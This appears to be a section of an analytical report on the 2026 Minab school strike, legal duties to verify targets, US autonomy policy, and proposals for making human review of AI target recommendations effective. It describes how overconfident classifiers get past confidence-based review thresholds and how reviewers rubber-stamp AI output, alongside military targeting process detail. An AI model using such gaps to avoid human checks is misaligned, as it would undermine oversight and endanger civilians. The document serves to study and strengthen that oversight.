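On 17 September 2026, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran applied the duty to the American strike on the Minab school. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

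The UN mission considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior commander's presence without adequately verifying it, and had neither updated its target data nor confirmed that the building was a military objective. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that this went beyond negligence and that the United States acted recklessly, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

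That last step is the hardest to prove. A negligent planner should have known of the risk, while a reckless one knew and went ahead. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a television documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said that staff had routinely warned their superiors about neglected records. He said internal rules required a review of developed targets every three to five years, but leaders accepted much slower updates. His is only one account, but it agrees with CNN's report that commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence.

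Both accounts suggest that people knew the database was generally unreliable, but neither shows that anyone who approved the strike had a specific reason to doubt its entry for this building. If one record in 500 was wrong, as in the earlier example, the risk for any single target would be 0.2 per cent, which few people would call substantial, but the chance of at least one wrong target among 1,000 would be about 86 per cent. The case for recklessness is much stronger if the legal test applies to the whole list rather than to each target, or if the true error rate was far higher.

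The word "indiscriminate" is also difficult to apply here, because it usually describes an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, and these missiles hit the building that the planners had chosen and believed to be military. Woodcock and Dorsey say that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard for civilians rather than a genuine accident. But after the 1999 embassy bombing, the report for the Yugoslavia tribunal advised against a criminal investigation, partly because another agency had given senior leaders the wrong information. Commanders who relied on the Defense Intelligence Agency's database could make a similar defence.

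Some lawyers who criticize the war also doubt the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) finds the analysis weak, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in the war. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The mission acknowledged that it had received no answers from the United States and had not seen the full results of the Pentagon's inquiry.

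A state can breach its duty to take precautions even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* alleges such a breach. Guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, which suggests that planners had chosen the building. Amnesty concludes that they failed to take feasible precautions. Lawfare, an American legal site, urged investigators to consider whether cuts to civilian protection staff had contributed.

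Iran also had a duty to take feasible precautions, and Boothby (2026) observes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that its authorities may have failed to do so, since the school stood beside a likely target. Such a failure would not release the United States from its duty to verify what it was attacking.

The White House rejected the report and said that only the Iranian government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, according to Gulf News. Neither statement, as reported there, explains what anyone did to verify the target. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. Even if true, that doesn't answer an accusation of recklessness. The report is not legally binding, but prosecutors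 could eventually use it.

### A rule for weapons

The main U.S. policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense (DoD) *Directive 3000.09*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The U.S. government described "appropriate" as a flexible term in a 2018 paper. The directive doesn't require a person to control a weapon manually.

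US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Testers must show that these weapons work in realistic conditions and test them again after significant changes. Senior officials must also approve some of these weapons before development and again before use.

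Software that only recommends targets to people is not a weapon under these definitions, so Maven doesn't need to pass those tests and reviews. In the Minab strike, both missiles worked correctly, as far as anyone has reported. The error was in the choice of target, which the directive leaves to a person without specifying what that person must check.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that merges sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's tests could then apply to software like Maven, but they would have to include false and outdated records, because Maven could process accurate records perfectly in testing and still pass on an error like the one at Minab. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the definitions over rewriting them completely, but also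 doubts that the current categories suit new uses of AI.

A new version of the directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter a week later how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The update was still pending in July, and no new text appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days.

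Congress may also write parts of the directive into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. The bill refers to human judgment but doesn't specify what that would involve.

### A targeting doctrine with optional vetting

A separate document, the joint targeting doctrine, covers the choice of targets. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 but has not published it. Bloomberg reviewed the doctrine, and the Los Angeles Times carried its report. Under the doctrine, commanders are responsible for the decision to strike, and they and their planners must distinguish military objectives from civilian ones. Under an updated section, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a "key update", regional commands are to set guidance on reducing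 civilian injuries and consider criteria for positive identification.

Vetting the intelligence behind a target remains an "optional process" that a commander may request. The Pentagon kept it optional two months after a strike that better vetting might have prevented. Nobody appears to have reported a later revision.

The law can require a step that doctrine makes optional. If a commander has weeks to prepare an attack and analysts are available, vetting is feasible, and Article 57 or its customary equivalent would require either vetting or another check at least as good. The commander has more reason to skip vetting during a fast operation with unexpected targets. Even compulsory vetting would not have saved the school if the reviewers had consulted only the faulty database.

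### Who checks the checkers

Because recommendation software falls outside Directive 3000.09, its oversight depends more on the Pentagon's general programme for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported that the office running that programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February, the month of the Minab strike. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, contrasts this shortage of staff with the department's push to develop AI faster.

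An office that supervises AI policy does not normally review individual targets, so the vacancies don't show that oversight would have prevented the strike. But the office is very small for a department in which more than 100,000 people now use Maven alone. Even ten people could do little more than set standards and ask other offices for evidence that they were meeting them.

On 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its report, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was expert opinion and not a new test, but the evidence from Gaza and Minab supports it.

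### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

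The new rules probably won't cover software such as Maven or Lavender, because the usual definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that leave the decision to a person. In 2025, Dorsey and Bo complained that the long debate about autonomous weapons had drawn attention away from decision-support systems. The experts could still change the definition, for instance by counting an approval as human intervention only if the person has a real opportunity to examine the target. If they keep the usual definition, an army could avoid the new rules by having an officer approve every target, even in a few seconds. That officer would still have a duty to verify the target.

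## Proposals for making the human check effective

The law requires an officer to verify a target but doesn't specify how to do so when software produces thousands of reports a day. Researchers have proposed ways to decide which reports people should check, and ways to get people to check them properly. Most of the measurements come from airports, mock trials and psychology laboratories, and how well they apply to war is uncertain.

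### Letting the software's confidence decide who looks

If analysts must inspect every detection, a fast recogniser creates a long queue, and mobile targets may drive away before anyone reaches them. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, propose an automatic controller that decides which steps need a person. It uses the recogniser's confidence in its label and the commander's tolerance for risk, both scored from 0 to 100. The commander sets the risk tolerance with a dial.

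The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the US Army War College researchers' example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high. Nine rules turn each pair of categories into a level of human involvement. One set of rules that fits their description is:

| | Low risk tolerance | Moderate | High |
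|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Maximum | Maximum | Moderate |
| Moderate confidence | Maximum | Moderate | Minimum |
| High confidence | Moderate | Minimum | Minimum |

At the maximum level, a person confirms the result of every step. At the minimum level, software does everything except the final authorisation, which always belongs to an officer. The moderate level is like the minimum, except that a person must inspect the result if the recogniser's confidence, or the software's estimate of the danger to friendly troops and civilians, fails a strict threshold.

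Suppose the recogniser reports a rocket launcher beside a barn with a confidence of 66, and the commander's tolerance is 33. The object is a well-drilling lorry with its mast folded flat. Four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If minimum involvement counts as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1, the result is 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5, which is within the range for moderate involvement (0.25 to 0.75). If the strict threshold is 80, the label's confidence of 66 is too low, so an analyst opens the image and has a good chance of recognising the lorry.

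Suppose it has snowed, and the recogniser, which was trained on summer pictures, gives the same wrong label with a confidence of 95. A confidence of 95 counts as entirely high, so only two rules apply, and the result is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. This still means moderate involvement, but no analyst looks because 95 passes the threshold. The software picks a weapon, and an officer receives a complete recommendation to approve. Under these rules, no analyst would look even if a commander turned the dial to zero.

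Having analysts inspect only low-confidence detections works well if the confidence scores are accurate. Suppose 600 detections have accurate scores of 95 per cent and 400 have accurate scores of 60 per cent. Then 30 of the first group and 160 of the second are wrong, so analysts who inspect only the 400 will see 84 per cent of the errors. But if all 1,000 detections came from the Air Force program that reported 90 per cent confidence and was right 25 per cent of the time, none would be inspected and about 750 would be wrong.

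Lowrance and colleagues know that classifiers fail on unfamiliar pictures, so they want analysts to search some of the raw images without the software's marks to find targets it missed. Checking a random sample of the software's detections would also expose false confidence. In the Air Force program, a sample of 20 would contain about 15 wrong detections, and analysts spending two minutes on each would discover this within 40 minutes.

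They also suggest that a later controller could use how often people corrected its past decisions to learn how much human involvement to require. This would be risky if reviewers clicked "accept" without looking, because the controller would learn that checks were unnecessary. They leave experiments with the design to future work.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst who does look at the drilling lorry may still be misled, because the picture is already labelled "launcher". An interface could mark the spot but hide the label until the analyst has typed an answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with 150 people who judged the guilt of fictional defendants from witness statements. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI contradicted the statements. In that case, 66 per cent of those who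 judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first.

Most of that advantage disappeared when the first group saw the AI's wrong answer and could respond to it. Only 43 per cent of them then gave the right verdict, against 34 per cent of the group that saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only ten of the 74 people who judged first adopted the AI's verdict outright, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. In targeting, such doubt would help if it delayed the attack, but a screen with only "approve" and "reject" would not record it.

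Other civilian results are mixed. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a benefit among trainee teachers, but also a risk that people may keep a wrong first answer when the advice is right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three methods of forcing people to think first reduced bias from the AI.

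Letting people choose when to see the AI's advice doesn't seem to help much either. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. When they had to request the AI's answer, they did so about a quarter of the time. Their overall accuracy was no better than when they always saw it, partly because they were more likely to follow advice they had asked for.

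The results from the mock trials suggest locking the analyst's first answer and sending any disagreement to another person, since the analyst may defer to the automated report. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and the analyst's first answers contradict 30 of those and 48 of the correct ones. A second reviewer spending ten minutes on each of the 78 disagreements would need 13 hours. The analyst would also have some extra work on all 1,000 reports. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which the methods that best reduced overreliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

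Reviewers can judge a target before seeing the system's conclusion only if they have evidence they can assess themselves. An analyst can identify a vehicle in a picture, but a reviewer in Gaza who had only a man's name and score could not have formed an independent opinion.

### A source the machine did not use

An army could instead require a second source before every planned strike. This is an old idea. Human Rights Watch (2026) says American forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using multiple intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian environment. According to PBS, after the White House approved the overall mission in Somalia, a strike there needed multiple confirmations of the target's location from the CIA or the military's special operations command.

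A target's identity can be wrong even after several confirmations of the location, for example if two agencies track a phone that a militant has given to his brother. The rule therefore has to specify what the second source confirms, and count original observations instead of reports.

Checking a target recommendation against an independent source gets harder as the software takes in more data, because a source that has already shaped the recommendation is a poor check on it. A command could withhold one source from the software, such as the latest drone image or a list of schools, and give it only to the reviewer. The software's recommendations might be slightly worse, but the reviewer could compare them with information the software had not used.

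Cases such as Minab and Kabul support requiring a second source for each target, because a public map or a list of aid offices might have exposed the error. The main drawback is lost targets. If one real target in ten has no second source, a strict rule would prevent, or at least delay, attacks on 100 of every 1,000 real targets.

### Dates and origins on every fact

Reviewers need to know how old each fact is and who first reported it to tell which facts need a second source. A label beside every line of a target record could show both. But the Minab case suggests that a warning alone is weak protection.

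*US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, a Straight Arrow News article citing CNN, reports that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's targeting systems. According to the Romanian channel Antena 3 CNN, a senior officer had to approve any site with such a warning before it could be added to the target list. The safeguard therefore failed even though it included both a warning label and a required human decision.

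The label may also have been too common to be useful. According to the same report, many of the targets had information more than ten years old. Suppose 600 of 1,000 records carry the label, including the only two that wrongly describe schools or clinics. A labeled record then has a 1 in 300 chance of being one of those two, compared with 1 in 500 for the whole list. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites hospital research in which a high volume of recommendations tired staff and made them much less likely to accept any.

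IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* reports that analysts had too little time to update every target description, so they began with mobile missile sites and aircraft, which seemed most dangerous to American forces. That order made sense for protecting troops, but it left the oldest descriptions on fixed sites, where civilians may have moved in over the years. Newer satellite images, from December 2025, showed dozens of people who appeared to be playing in the schoolyard.

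A more specific label might show that the description "naval facility" came from one database entry and that nobody had compared it with an image since a given date, and it should link to the latest image. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A percentage would be a poor substitute for the date, because in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, teachers who saw a high percentage for "AI content" gave lower marks to identical work.

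An expiry date would be stronger than a label. A fixed site would drop off the list after, say, a year, until somebody looked at a new image. A commander might need to bypass the rule in an emergency, but could be required to write a reason for each site. At two minutes each, 600 exceptions would take a senior officer 20 hours. Analysts could check the same sites in 50 hours at five minutes each, so waiving the rule in bulk would no longer be the easy option.

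### Planting false reports in the queue

A commander cannot use any of these measures to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airports test their security officers' attention by adding pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags, then telling the officer afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require this practice, called threat image projection, and use the results to identify officers who miss too much, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

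Such tests may also improve the search itself. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for rare letters among similar ones, and the researchers mixed in extra screens that contained a target and were followed by feedback. In an eye-tracking version of the experiment, 32 students found 75.6 per cent of the real targets with the extra screens, compared with 68.0 per cent without them, and did so without increasing false alarms.

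The benefit didn't carry over to different targets. When students searched for two letters but the test screens contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. The test screens also slowed students moderately. In the first experiment, the researchers added 50 test screens to 250 ordinary ones, and students spent about 8 per cent longer on ordinary screens that had no target.

Most reports in a targeting queue may be correct, so false ones may be rare. To test reviewers, staff could write reports that convincingly describe known schools, clinics and farm buildings as military targets, and mix them with the real ones. If a reviewer approved 15 of 50 such reports, the miss rate for that kind of error would be about 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 19 to 44 per cent. At 72 seconds each, the 50 false reports would take the reviewer one hour.

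The planted errors would have to include outdated records, mistranslations and missing evidence as well as mislabelled lorries. They would also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that unrealistic images could make the airport tests less effective, and an analyst who learned to spot the tests might be careful only with them. The worst possible failure is far more serious than at an airport, because a planted report that left the queue by mistake could lead to an attack on a real school. The system would have to stop planted reports from reaching anyone who could fire, whatever the reviewer decided.

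### Moving judgement upstream

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that efforts to improve the human check focus on the least reliable part of the process. In his example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They have to judge it by its movements, the timing and how close it is to other threats. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue.

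Santoro also answers the objection that combat is too varied for a model to learn. He argues that a situation too difficult for a model trained on extensive data will probably also be too difficult for one tired person with seconds to decide. Every system must balance missed threats against mistaken attacks, and Santoro thinks leaders should set that balance in advance instead of leaving it to each operator. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks.

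Human intervention sometimes makes things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But catapult launches closely resemble one another, and the computer measures the aircraft it is flying, whereas targeting software may have only an old description of a building.

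Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator knows no more than the system, a condition he states himself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado knew little more than the system, and tighter criteria set before the war would have helped more than telling the crew to think harder.

In several other cases, people had information that the system lacked. An Israeli officer saw that a list of supposed militants was a list of students taking an exam. A designer is unlikely to have written a rule for that spreadsheet. An analyst noticed changes at the Minab school years before the strike, and an aid agency official understood scenes in the Kabul video that military analysts had misread. Santoro could fairly reply that the Israeli officer was there by luck and that the other two people's knowledge saved nobody, but that is a reason to give such people a reliable way to stop a strike.

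His reply about novelty also assumes that the person must solve the strange case, when it is often enough to notice that something is strange and wait. The officer with the spreadsheet, for example, didn't need to work out who the real militants were.

People under pressure can also relax or ignore rules set in advance. Israeli officers lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran short of targets, and American commanders disregarded the warnings on Iranian records. The American example partly supports Santoro, because a late human decision overrode a built-in safeguard. For planned strikes, one answer is to let any reviewer stop a strike but allow no single commander to waive a required check. This wouldn't suit air defence, where stopping an engagement may let a missile through.

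### Training and minimum review times

Reviewers need to know where a particular system fails. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users. As an example of what can happen without them, they cite Tesla's 2023 recall of two million cars over misuse of its driver assistance. Tesla sent a software update with an optional text summary, and drivers needed no training or certification. Under such standards, the Pentagon's plan to adopt new language models quickly would require users to requalify often.

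Airport security has a longer record with training than the military does. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that officers need both initial and repeated computer-based training to reach and keep a high detection rate, and international rules require this training. The West Point cadets' results also suggest that skill at recognising aircraft helps people catch a machine's errors. Kahn thinks militaries could do better than companies here because they have more control over how their users train.

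Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, with detailed logs and a named person accountable for each engagement. If there are three stages and each review takes five minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 250 hours. Keeping the logs would take little work by comparison, and they would show which reviewers had opened the evidence.

A minimum review time is simpler to enforce. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites studies in which small obstacles, such as an extra click, slowed people down and reduced their reliance on AI. But forced delays did not correct the tendency to miss rare targets, and a reviewer can wait for a five-minute timer to expire without examining anything.

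A better design would lock the "approve" button until the reviewer has opened a recent image and typed what the building appears to be. If each review took five minutes, 20 people would make 240 decisions an hour, far short of the 1,000 that Army leaders want. Reaching 1,000 would take about 83 people.

### When a slower check costs lives

Some commanders would find that unacceptably slow. General Kurilla, who headed Central Command before Cooper, said the command had built a system to attack more than 1,000 targets a day, according to KTVZ. Lowrance and colleagues expect thousands of targets a day in a war between large armies, many of them vehicles that will move or fire if nobody attacks them first. A launcher that escapes during a review may kill soldiers or civilians elsewhere.

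A check saves more lives than it costs if:

P(wrong) × P(caught) × deaths from a mistaken attack > P(right) × P(escapes) × deaths the target then causes

Suppose 5 per cent of reports of launchers in open country are wrong, a ten-minute check catches half of those errors, and a mistaken attack kills four people. The check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.1 lives per report. If 30 per cent of real launchers escape during the check and each then kills two people, the delay leads to 0.95 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.57 deaths per report, so attacking without the check would be better.

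Now suppose reports wrongly describe a fixed building in one case out of 500. A check again catches half of the errors, but a mistaken attack kills 100 people, so the check also saves 0.002 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.1 lives on average. If waiting a day gives the enemy only a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the site to kill two people, the delay leads to about 0.002 deaths on average, one fiftieth of the number the check prevents.

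The numbers are invented and count every life equally, but they show why review time should vary by target. The War College controller can accept more inputs. Two useful ones would be whether the target can escape and how many people a mistaken strike could kill. The death estimate must come from outside the target record, because the record may describe a school as a naval facility.
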